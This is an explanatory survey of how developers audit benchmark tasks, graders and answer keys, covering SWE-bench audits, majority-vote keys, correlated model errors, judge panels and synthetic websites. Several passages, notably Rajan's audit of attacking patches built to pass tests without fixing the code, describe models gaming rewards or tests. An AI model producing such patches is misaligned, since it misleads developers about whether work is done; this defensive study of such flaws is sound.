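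This method depends on the quality of the reader. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) introduces model-based scanners that search records of attempts for broken tools, ambiguous answer formats and other flaws. The scanners found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks but missed other flaws, and their accuracy varied considerably between benchmarks and models.

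A grader can reject correct work even if some rollouts pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the instruction doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it knew from Django's release notes when the parameter was added.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI identified those 31 tasks in an audit it published in February 2026. The audit covered 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the tests enforced a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the instruction didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

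OpenAI audited tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate applies only to those tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover every task.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), used an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the pipeline's review, agents ran tests, inspected the repository and studied common failures, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the human review, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the pipeline's analysis.

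The pipeline identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

OpenAI does not report how many tasks appear in both counts. At least 163 must, because the counts of 200 and 249 come from the same 286 tasks (200 + 249 − 286 = 163). OpenAI's 74% overlap figure refers to categories of defect, not tasks.

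Much of the gap between the two counts comes from tests that check too little, which can cause false accepts. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the pipeline did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the two rates are close, at roughly 25% and 23%, and most of the remaining defects cause false rejects. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many defects the filter missed.

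### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection, later repaired the benchmark. After two earlier rounds of fixes, they ran two audits over all 731 tasks. In the artifact audit, a model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its flags, leaving 161 flagged tasks. In the failure audit, four agent set-ups attempted every task, and a judging model attributed each failure to the agent or the task. This audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the artifact audit had missed, so rollouts add something to reading the task alone.

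Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the 200 flagged tasks and rejected the flags on 45 of them. If the instruction was at fault, they edited it. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the edited instruction. The engineers kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. If the tests or the environment were at fault, they set the task aside. A final review of the whole set led to changes in 340 more tasks.

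In total, the project repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, or 480 of 731. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grading set-up or container | 228 | 19 |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
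| Instruction gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 66% total includes 223 tasks where the only specific change was to the grading files, for instance to run only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's, so it is not a rate of false rejects. Omitted requirements and contradictions account for 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, close to the 23–25% from OpenAI's audit. Only 15 of those 156 are contradictions, so a tool such as SpecGuard covers a small part of the problem.

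Only 25 of the 119 repairs in the first row came from flags that the engineers confirmed, and the other 94 came from the final review. The two audits may have missed many of the omissions, or the final reviewers may have applied a stricter standard.

### How far these rates apply to machine-built tasks

People wrote the code and instructions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and experts screened many of the tasks. These benchmarks' defect rates don't transfer directly to tasks that models build, which could have more or fewer false rejects.

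A builder model can write the instruction from the finished tests, which should reduce the number of graders that reject correct work. Scale-SWE's instructions were written this way, and Liu and colleagues' agent had to add requirements to only 11.8% of the Scale-SWE tasks it kept, compared with 26.6% for SWE-rebench V2. But the agent still judged 18.1% of Scale-SWE's graders over-restrictive, so tests can require one particular implementation even when the instruction is complete.

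Machine-generated environments may have more over-strict tests than SWE-bench Verified because humans haven't screened them. According to *Veritas*, when 93 developers reviewed 1,699 unscreened SWE-bench tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Aggarwal and Hu's method caught 89% of over-strict tasks and wrongly rejected 4% of sound ones. If those rates held, about 3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it passed would still be over-strict, compared with about 15% of the tasks it passed from a pool that was 61% over-strict to begin with.

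Graders written by models also tend to be too strict. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write graders for 222 tasks and ran the graders on 4,993 labelled solutions. Depending on the model, the graders accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong ones. In the detailed records, which cover nine models, at least 87.9% of the false rejects came from graders that rejected every solution to their task, a fault that a reference run would expose.

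A reference run may not expose a mistake that the builder makes in both the grader and the reference solution. Yin and colleagues found a banking task whose grader rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of allowed operations omitted a permitted look-up. The model that built the task had tested the grader on its own solution, which also left out the look-up. A solution written by a different model from the instruction alone is more likely to reveal this kind of mistake.

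## Checking the answer keys of generated mathematics and reasoning problems

A mathematics task often has no code to run, so the grader compares the solver's final answer with a stored answer, called the key. If a model generated the problem, it usually wrote the key too, so the key is only as reliable as that model's working.

The reference and untouched runs don't help check the answer key. The reference run submits the key as the answer and earns 1 even if the key is wrong, and the untouched run submits nothing and earns 0.

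*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a generated problem: how many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares? The answer is 30. A builder model that omitted the divisor 1 would write 29 as the key. Training would then give a score of 0 to every correct solution and 1 to any solution with the same mistake.

### Solving the problem again

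The simplest check is to have a solver model attempt the problem several times without seeing the answer key. If its most common answer differs from the key, the developer discards the problem or replaces the key. Some systems do without the builder's key. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model generates the problems, and the majority answer among a solver's attempts becomes the key.

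Voting removes a solver's occasional mistakes, but not those it makes most of the time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to questions from GPQA Diamond, a human-written benchmark of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes on these questions, but they could be just as consistently wrong on problems that are hard for them.

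Asking the same model again adds little because its errors tend to repeat. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) tested models on judgements such as whether evidence supports a claim, and found that taking the majority of three samples from one model reduced the measured loss by only 0.001 on average.

Voted keys are also least reliable on hard problems, which are the new problems developers most want. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that, when the model supplying the answers did not improve, accuracy on the newly labelled mathematics problems fell steeply as the problems got harder.

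### What agreement between two solvers is worth

Suppose that two solvers each answer 80% of problems correctly, and that a developer keeps a problem only if they agree, using their shared answer as the key. If their errors are independent and each error is equally likely to be any of ten wrong answers, they give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.4% of problems. In general, with accuracy *a* and *m* equally likely wrong answers:

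share of agreed keys that are wrong = [(1 − *a*)² / *m*] / [*a*² + (1 − *a*)² / *m*]

Suppose instead that both solvers are right on 70% of problems and give the same wrong answer on 10%. Only the first is right on another 10%, and only the second is right on the remaining 10%. Each solver is still right 80% of the time.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both give the right answer | 64.0% | 70.0% |
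| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| They disagree | 35.6% | 20.0% |
| Agreed keys that are wrong | 0.6% | 12.5% |

The solvers are equally accurate in both columns, but the share of wrong keys differs by a factor of twenty. The developer can't use accuracy alone to tell the two cases apart. The shared-error case even looks better, because the solvers agree more often.

Adding more votes doesn't fix errors that solvers share. If a hundred solvers all make the same mistake on the same 10% of problems, a majority vote can correct scattered errors on the other 90%, but a tenth of the answer keys stay wrong. Requiring all hundred to agree makes the dataset worse, because every problem with the shared mistake passes, while one solver's slip is enough to remove a sound problem.

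Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together when they judge whether claims are true. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

With error rates of 20%, this is 4% plus 16% times *ρ*, so the shared-error column above corresponds to a correlation of 0.375. This value is realistic, since errors within a model family had an average correlation of 0.36 when Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activations of 15 open models.

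Using a solver from another family, a common remedy, lowered the correlation to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different method of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered more than their families. Similarly, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference in error correlation between same-family pairs of models and other pairs.

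If two solvers are both wrong, their answers may still differ, which would expose the problem. A numerical question has many possible wrong answers, but most solvers can make the same tempting mistake. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. With only a few options, wrong answers are more likely to match by chance than in open-ended mathematics.

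Choosing among models' open-ended answers also fails when every answer is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found mathematics and coding questions that every model got wrong. Better solvers make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

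### Accepting a key after any match

A pipeline can also use solvers to confirm an existing answer key. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aryabhata 2* for a model trained on Indian entrance-exam questions. The questions came from the question bank of PhysicsWallah, an education company, and were not machine-generated, but some of the original keys were still wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved each question once, and a second model judged whether its answer matched the key. This confirmed about 80% of the keys. Four new attempts at each remaining question confirmed another 8%, and sixteen at each question still unconfirmed after that confirmed another 4%. The pipeline discarded the rest, reducing the dataset from 1.36 million questions to 1.25 million.

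One match at any stage was enough for a key to pass. This rule keeps hard questions that the solver rarely gets right, but it also gives a wrong key up to 21 chances to match a wrong answer. The table shows how often a wrong key would pass, assuming independent attempts.

| Chance that one attempt matches the wrong key | Survives 1 attempt | Survives 5 attempts | Survives 21 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
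| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 19.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 65.9% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The bottom row describes a solver that guesses at random on a question with four options, where nearly every wrong key would survive. If the solver finds the right answer to a hard question 5% of the time, a correct key also has a 65.9% chance of surviving, so a rare match isn't enough to tell a hard question with a correct key from a question with a wrong one.

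The 4% of keys confirmed only in the last stage, roughly 54,000, are therefore the most doubtful. Rastogi and colleagues do not report a human check of the accepted keys, so the share of wrong keys that the screening catches is unknown. Requiring the key to be the most common answer would catch more wrong keys but discard more hard questions.

### Voting on the outputs of programs

Programming tasks need answer keys too, because each test pairs an input with an expected output. In *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models wrote competitive-programming tasks, candidate solutions and test inputs. No person supplied the outputs, so the pipeline ran all the solutions on each input and took the most common output as correct.

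It then used the voted tests to choose a reference solution. It split the tests at random into two halves and scored every candidate on the first half, giving tests with larger input files up to four times as much weight. If the winner didn't also come top on the other half, scored without weights, the pipeline discarded the task. This guards against a solution that wins by luck on a few tests, but not against a mistake shared by most of the candidates, because the same vote produced the tests in both halves.

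Wu and colleagues tested the voting on 500 human-made tasks from the TACO dataset, for which the correct outputs are known. A vote among four solutions from one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, gave the correct output 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.7% for eight solutions and 95.1% for sixteen. Going from four solutions to sixteen removed only about an eighth of the errors.

In a second experiment on 500 TACO tasks, four solutions from the same model scored 89.9%, while two from that model plus two from Qwen3-235B scored 92.6%. Adding four more votes to the mixed pool raised this to 92.9%. The mixture helped more than the extra votes did, but Wu and colleagues did not test four solutions from Qwen3-235B alone, so the gain could come from using a more accurate model rather than from mixing families.

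People checked a random sample of 150 synthetic tasks from the set used for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate the solutions.

| What the reviewers checked | Share of tasks that passed |
|---|---:|
| The task is well defined | 90.0% |
| The reference solution is correct | 87.3% |
| The voted test outputs are correct | 87.3% |

About 19 of the 150 tasks had wrong voted outputs. In 94% of these errors, the expected output was empty because the task asked for a function but did not say how the program should read input or print results. Programs that define a function and print nothing would all produce the same empty output, which is presumably why the vote accepted it. A program that does nothing would also pass such a test, so grading the untouched task would catch this fault without voting.

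Wu and colleagues added a rule that rejects tests with this fault. If the rule removed exactly the affected tasks, about 1 of the remaining 132 or so would have wrong outputs (0.8%), but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. They do not report a second audit after adding the rule. They reserve more strongly verified data for reinforcement learning, where a wrong output directly changes the reward, so the audited rates may not apply to that data.

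### Computing the answer

For some problems a program can find the answer without a vote. This one counts the square divisors of 10! by trying every candidate:

```python
from math import factorial, isqrt

n = factorial(10)
print(sum(n % (k * k) == 0 for k in range(1, isqrt(n) + 1)))  # 30
```

A program that tries every candidate doesn't use the prime-factor reasoning a solver normally would, so an error in that reasoning wouldn't affect the result. The program still depends on a correct reading of the problem. If the model writing it doesn't count 1 as a square, it could start the range at 2 and get 29 again.

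Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Lai and colleagues have a builder model write an indefinite integral together with its solution. A symbolic algebra library, SymPy, differentiates the solution and checks that the result equals the function in the problem. One of the generated problems asks for the integral of

*f*(*x*) = [*e*ˣ(2*x* + 1) − 1] / (2√*x*)

A screener can check the answer key to an integration problem by differentiating it, without working out the integral. If the key is *F*(*x*) = √*x*(*e*ˣ − 1), for example, its derivative is the integrand *f*(*x*), so the key is correct. Lai and colleagues describe this kind of check as nearly 100% reliable. However, software can fail to recognise that two complicated expressions are equal, and the check would then discard a sound problem.

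They also trained a solver on the checked problems. Its score on a set of competition-level integrals rose from 28.8% to 51.0%, while a solver trained with R-Zero's method reached 30.5%. The methods differ in other ways too, including how the builder learns to write problems, so the answer keys may not account for the whole gap.

Few kinds of mathematics can be checked so easily. For general problems, Lai and colleagues use fixed rules to reject problems with missing or multiple final answers, and then a model judges whether the problem and its key are valid. That judge can make the same mistakes as the builder, as can a second solver.

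Another option is to generate problems from code. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes coding tasks and learns to solve them. According to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), an environment validates each proposed task, which also provides a known answer. If the task is to predict what a program returns for a given input, running the program gives the answer.

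This makes the key correct by construction, provided the program gives the same output every time. It also limits the problems to those a program can produce. If a model then turns the code into a word problem, the words may describe a different calculation, and running the code won't reveal the mismatch.

### Matching an answer to the key

A correct key can still cause false rejects if the grader doesn't treat equivalent answers as equal. For example, "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" may all be correct, but they are different strings. The same fault can make a vote among solvers pick the wrong answer. Suppose five of eight solvers are right, but two write "1/2", two write "0.5" and one writes "50%". If the other three all write "1/4", then "1/4" wins a vote on the exact text.

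Rastogi and colleagues apply three rules in order and accept the first match. The first compares the text, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. The second compares numbers and accepts an answer *a* for a key *b* if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ max(0.01 × max(|*a*|, |*b*|), 0.01)

The third uses a symbolic algebra tool to test whether two expressions are equal.

The numerical rule allows for rounding, but it also accepts some wrong answers. If the correct answer to a counting problem is 250, the rule accepts 251, because the permitted difference is 2.51. If the correct answer is 0.004, it accepts 0. A safer grader would require an exact match for whole numbers and set the tolerance for other answers according to the precision the problem requires.

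Rastogi and colleagues used a model to judge whether answers matched when they confirmed their keys, but in training only fixed rules determined the reward. The model could therefore confirm a key by accepting an equivalent answer that the rules would later reject. Rastogi and colleagues report that the rules covered almost all cases in practice, but they give no false-reject rate. Running the confirmed solutions through the training grader would expose these mismatches.

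Allowing for differences in format doesn't help when a problem has several different correct answers and the key lists only one. If the task is to find an input for which a program returns 12, the grader should run the program on the solver's input instead of comparing it with a stored one. If the task is to find an indefinite integral and *F*(*x*) is correct, then *F*(*x*) plus any constant is also correct, and a grader that differentiates the answer would accept them all.

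### Training on the majority answer

A developer can also determine answer keys by majority vote during training instead of before it. The model attempts a problem several times, the majority answer becomes the key, and each attempt that matches it earns the reward. The key can therefore change as training changes the model.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in this way on 7,500 human-made mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. Its accuracy rose at first but later collapsed, until it answered almost every problem with "1". In their analysis of the training attempts, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. Meanwhile, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, with one point for agreeing and one for formatting.

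The collapse reinforces itself. When "1" wins a few votes, training makes it more likely on all problems, because they share the same model parameters, and it then wins more votes. Once all eight attempts agree, the reward no longer pushes the model to change.

A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, took longer to collapse. Its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% before falling to 75.1%. Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by excluding the final answer from the update, so that the reward changed only the reasoning before it. Even with this fix, increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 64 made training take five times as long but left the average benchmark score at 34.4%.

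Voted rewards can still work well for a while. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the number of wrong answers matters less than whether the errors push the model in the same direction. Each training update combines many problems, and in their measurements a problem's own contribution explained less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If errors on different problems are unrelated, they largely cancel out, while the correct rewards add up.

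They calculate that if each reward has a probability *ε* of being flipped at random, the expected update is (1 − 2*ε*) times the correct one. With 20% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 60% as large but points in the same direction. To test this, they compared the expected updates from different rewards on the same attempts. In the table, 1 means the same direction as the update from true answers, 0 means no relation and a negative value means the update points away from it. Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

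| Source of wrong rewards | Wrong rewards | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips that depend on the length of the response | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Flips that depend on the length of the response | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

This is compatible with the collapse that Ye and colleagues observed, because answering "1" on every problem is an extreme case of a shared error. Wilson and colleagues followed their training runs for only 20 steps, which may have been too few for the same collapse to appear.

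Training on correct keys still worked better. After 20 steps, the model trained on votes solved 77.2% of problems in MATH-500, a human-made benchmark, while the model trained on true answers solved 84.5%. Both started at 74.7%. These scores are based on the majority of 64 answers to each problem.

The argument may not extend to keys that a pipeline stores before training. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen copy of the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the model in training, but delivered much less of the correct update. Generated problems add another risk, because a builder may make the same mistake in thousands of keys, and those errors don't cancel out.

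## Asking several models to review tasks and graders

Models can also review a task without attempting it. They read the instruction, the environment and the grader and look for faults, or they answer a narrower question, such as whether a test rejects a known wrong solution. This kind of review can catch an ambiguous sentence that no program would, and it doesn't need a working container. However, the verdict hasn't been checked by running anything, so developers often ask several models and treat their agreement as evidence that it is right.

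### What agreement measures

Two reviewers who each pass 95% of tasks at random will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

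In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), two models reviewed 169 patches for SWE-smith tasks, which are made by deliberately breaking real code. Each patch had passed its task's tests but behaved differently from the reference solution on a case that the instruction describes. The models judged whether each patch was a wrong fix, which would make it a false accept.

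| | Sonnet 5.5: wrong fix | Sonnet 5.5: not shown wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5.5: wrong fix | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Opus 5.5: not shown wrong | 32 | 77 | 109 |
| Total | 88 | 81 | 169 |

The models gave the same label to 133 of the 169 patches, or 78.7%. By chance, both would label 18.5% of patches "wrong" (60/169 × 88/169) and 30.9% "not shown wrong", for a total chance agreement of 49.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.787 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.494) = 0.58.

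Kappa is calculated without the correct answers, so it measures how consistently the reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Two models that always make the same mistakes have a kappa of 1. No person labelled these patches, so it is unclear whether 60 or 88 is closer to the true number of wrong fixes. Kappa measures correctness only when it compares a reviewer with a source of truth, such as the result of running a test.

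### How many votes a panel is worth

Answer keys showed that solvers share errors, and reviewers do too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could raise this to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

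The answers counted as correct were the majority views of 100 people, and a third of the questions were the ones people disagreed on most. So some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Agreement between models was a better sign that a label was correct in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study of product data. A model wrote 12,726 product listings, each with a label stating whether the text supported a given fact, contradicted it or did neither. Seven models, each with three prompts, then voted on every label. The pipeline accepted a label without human review if the majority agreed with it, and an expert decided if the majority disagreed.

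An expert later checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12 (3.0%), all from the 300 on which the panel had split. The other 100 labels were unanimous, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 3% among unanimous labels. A second expert, who couldn't see the first one's decisions, overturned five of the 400.

The original label was wrong in 946 of the 1,416 cases that went to an expert. After adjusting for the mix of unanimous and split votes, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 270, or 2.4%, of the 11,310 accepted labels were also wrong. By this estimate, the panel caught roughly 78% of the wrong labels and disputed about 4% of the correct ones.

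The panel's 21 votes carried only about as much information as 2.6 independent votes, so the number of votes can't explain the good result. The questions were fairly objective, and a label also had to match the one intended when the listing was generated. Reviewing a training environment is harder because it requires working out how several files interact.

### Reviewing synthetic websites

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* tests review on fully synthetic environments. Models generated 500 websites in six domains, including shopping, banking and healthcare. Each had 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks with success conditions that a program could check. A search program then looked for clicks and form entries that would satisfy each task's condition, and found them for only 48.6% of the tasks.

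One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button updated the page but not the cart in the database. Each page looked plausible, but no solver could have completed the task, because success required an order marked "placed" and no button on the site could create one.

The study compares five methods for finding such defects. All five repair the defects they find instead of discarding the task. The researchers measured the methods' accuracy against defects they had labelled by hand.

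| Method | Labelled defects found | Reports that were real defects | Tasks with a working solution after repair | Tokens per website |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No checks | – | – | 48.6% | – |
| Fixed rules for links, pages and database fields | 39.4% | 96.1% | 53.2% | 0 |
| One review by GPT-4 | 66.7% | 78.4% | 70.4% | 41,800 |
| Self-consistency: majority of five reviews | 73.6% | 83.1% | 79.6% | 207,400 |
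| AutoGen, a general multi-agent framework | 79.5% | 86.7% | 88.7% | 154,200 |
| The study's method | 87.2% | 91.5% | 94.8% | 116,400 |

The fixed rules are rarely wrong but miss most defects. People completed 27.2% of tasks after rule-based repairs, compared with 36.9% before, so fixing links and database fields was not enough to make the sites usable. A single model review finds more defects, but more than a fifth of its reports are false, and acting on a false report can damage a working page.

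The study's method combines the fixed rules with four specialized reviewers, which check page structure, content, consistency between pages and whether tasks can be completed. When one finds a defect, the relevant reviewer rechecks whatever the defect could affect. A broken link, for example, triggers a new check of the tasks that use it. The system repairs the defects in order of dependency and repeats the process.

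Dividing the work this way helps more than adding votes. A reduced version of the method used about as many tokens as a single review and raised the share of tasks with a working solution to 87.4%. Five general reviews used almost five times as many tokens and reached 79.6%.

The most important reviewer looks for a sequence of actions that completes the task. Removing it lowered the share of tasks with a working solution from 94.8% to 75.6%, and the success rate of a model trained on the websites from 58.7% to 38.5%. Removing any other reviewer did less harm.

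The 94.8% figure could be too high, because the repair process continues until its own search finds a solution. A separately written search program found solutions for 92.9% of a sample, and researchers could complete 91.7% of the tasks they replayed by hand. These checks confirm that an agent can earn the reward on most tasks, but not that the success condition matches the instruction.

To measure the effect on training, the researchers trained a small model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on the synthetic websites and tested it on three existing web benchmarks.

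| Training environments | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchecked | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, with a reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired, with added rewards for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The middle row better shows how much screening helped, because the last row also includes a change to the reward. Screening clearly improved results on WebShop and MiniWoB++, but the gain on WebArena is within the margin of error.

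The researchers also put individual defects back into repaired websites. Faults that made a task impossible were less common than bad content, such as a malformed date, but did more damage to training. A reviewer that finds many small content errors may therefore be less useful than one that finds a few impossible tasks.

### Checking a judge's verdicts by running the tests

A program can check the answers to some review questions. Rajan used tasks from the human-filtered SWE-bench Verified. An attacking model had produced patches for these tasks that were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. A model wrote new tests to reject those patches, and a judging model read each test and decided whether it would work. A test works if the reference solution passes it and the attacking patch fails it. In most runs, the verdict was a majority of three votes. Rajan then ran the tests to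 check the verdicts.

The judge said 92 times that a test would block the patch.

| Result of running the test | Verdicts |
|---|---:|
| It blocks the patch, as the judge said | 31 |
| It rejects the reference solution | 14 |
| It accepts both the reference solution and the patch | 16 |
| The run could not decide, for example because the patch would not apply | 31 |

Running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's verdicts, and the judge was right on 31 of them (51%). All 14 tests that rejected the reference solution came from the one set-up that didn't try each test on that solution first. In the other set-ups, the judge was right on 26 of 42 verdicts (62%).

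Across 168 pairs of tests and patches, the kappa between the judge and the test runs was 0.41. Here kappa measures correctness, because it compares the judge's labels with the results of running the code. The comparison covers only tests that accepted the reference solution, so it leaves out the 14 worst errors. The judge labeled 47 of the pairs "blocks" and was right on 31. A kappa of 0.41 implies that it also missed about 27 tests that did work, nearly half of the working tests.

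Extra votes showed no sign of helping. In the set-ups that first ran each test on the reference solution, three-vote verdicts were right 17 times out of 31 and single-vote verdicts 9 times out of 11. These samples are too small to show that one vote is better.

The errors matter more when a developer relies on the judge to approve whole tasks. Without the reference run, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight hackable tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. A task counts as fixed only if the new tests block every known wrong patch, so one bad verdict can lead a developer to approve a task that is still hackable.

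### An audit of 168 benchmarks

A reviewer with access to files and a command line can investigate a task in more depth. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 review 34,285 tasks from 168 existing benchmarks. For each problem it found, the agent had to cite the relevant file, explain the consequences and suggest a fix. It did not see any attempts at the tasks in this audit.

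The agent reported major issues, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding and 20.6% in tool-use tasks, but over 40% in medicine and safety. These rates are for benchmarks rather than machine-built training tasks, and they are based on the agent's reports, which may include false alarms.

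In one of several tests of the reports, Wang and colleagues had people review 56 of the major issues. The reviewers fully confirmed 73%, or 91% including partly correct reports. If that 73% rate held for all the reported major issues, roughly 19% of all tasks would have a confirmed major issue, not counting issues the agent missed. This estimate is loose because the sample came from only 12 prominent benchmarks.

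Wang and colleagues estimated how many real defects the agent finds by using repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. An earlier Claude model, which could also read records of attempts at the tasks, found 14 of the 21 issues, or 17 including partial matches. On two scientific benchmarks with lists of known defects, it found 15 of 24 and 10 of 12. So even a capable agent may miss a third of the problems that people think are worth fixing.

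Records of attempts considerably change what the agent finds. On benchmarks it audited both with and without them, only 53% of the major issues it found with the records also appeared as major when it read the task alone. On SWE-bench Verified, people fully confirmed 23 of 25 major issues (92%) that it reported with the records. The rate for reading alone was 73%, but that sample came from a different set of benchmarks.

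### Comparing a weak model with a strong one

Comparing the rewards that several models earn can also reveal a faulty grader, without asking the models to review it. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) generated text-based game environments from 100 themes and tested each with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker model consistently earned higher rewards, the pipeline discarded the environment, on the assumption that its rewards were close to random.

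About three quarters (74.7%) of the environments that had passed the earlier checks also passed this one. It removed about 22 of the original 100, more than the checks for crashes and for playable levels combined, and left 65. Environments whose themes people had reviewed and edited passed more often (87.0%) than those with purely machine-written themes (70.3%), which suggests that the check detects real flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer inconsistent rules in the edited environments.

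The comparison is useful because it needs neither a reference solution nor a judge. However, if neither model can earn any reward, they tie and the environment passes. If the grader has a shortcut, the stronger model may be better at finding it, which makes the environment look sound. The check could also discard a sound environment that suits the weaker model. Without human labels for the discarded environments, the share of flawed environments it catches and the share of sound ones it discards are unknown.

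### When to read and when to run

Reading the task is necessary to find problems of meaning, such as instructions that are ambiguous or leave out a requirement. In the benchmark audit, 65% of the major issues in mathematics were in the instructions, which a reference run doesn't use.

Some results from running code also need a reader to interpret them. The 169 patches in the kappa example came from a set of 873 that Rajan compared with reference solutions by running both. If every difference on a case described in the instruction counted as an error, 19.4% of the patches would be wrong fixes. After reading them, Opus judged that only 6.9% were. Many of the other differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. In 15 cases, the patch followed the instruction more closely than the reference solution did.

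Developers should answer questions about what a program does by running code, not by having models vote. Such questions include whether a test rejects a patch and whether a container includes Git. Rajan recommends running each new test on both the reference solution and the wrong patch, and counting an error or a skipped run as a failure. The second rule matters because programs can fail silently. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and then ran the tests anyway.

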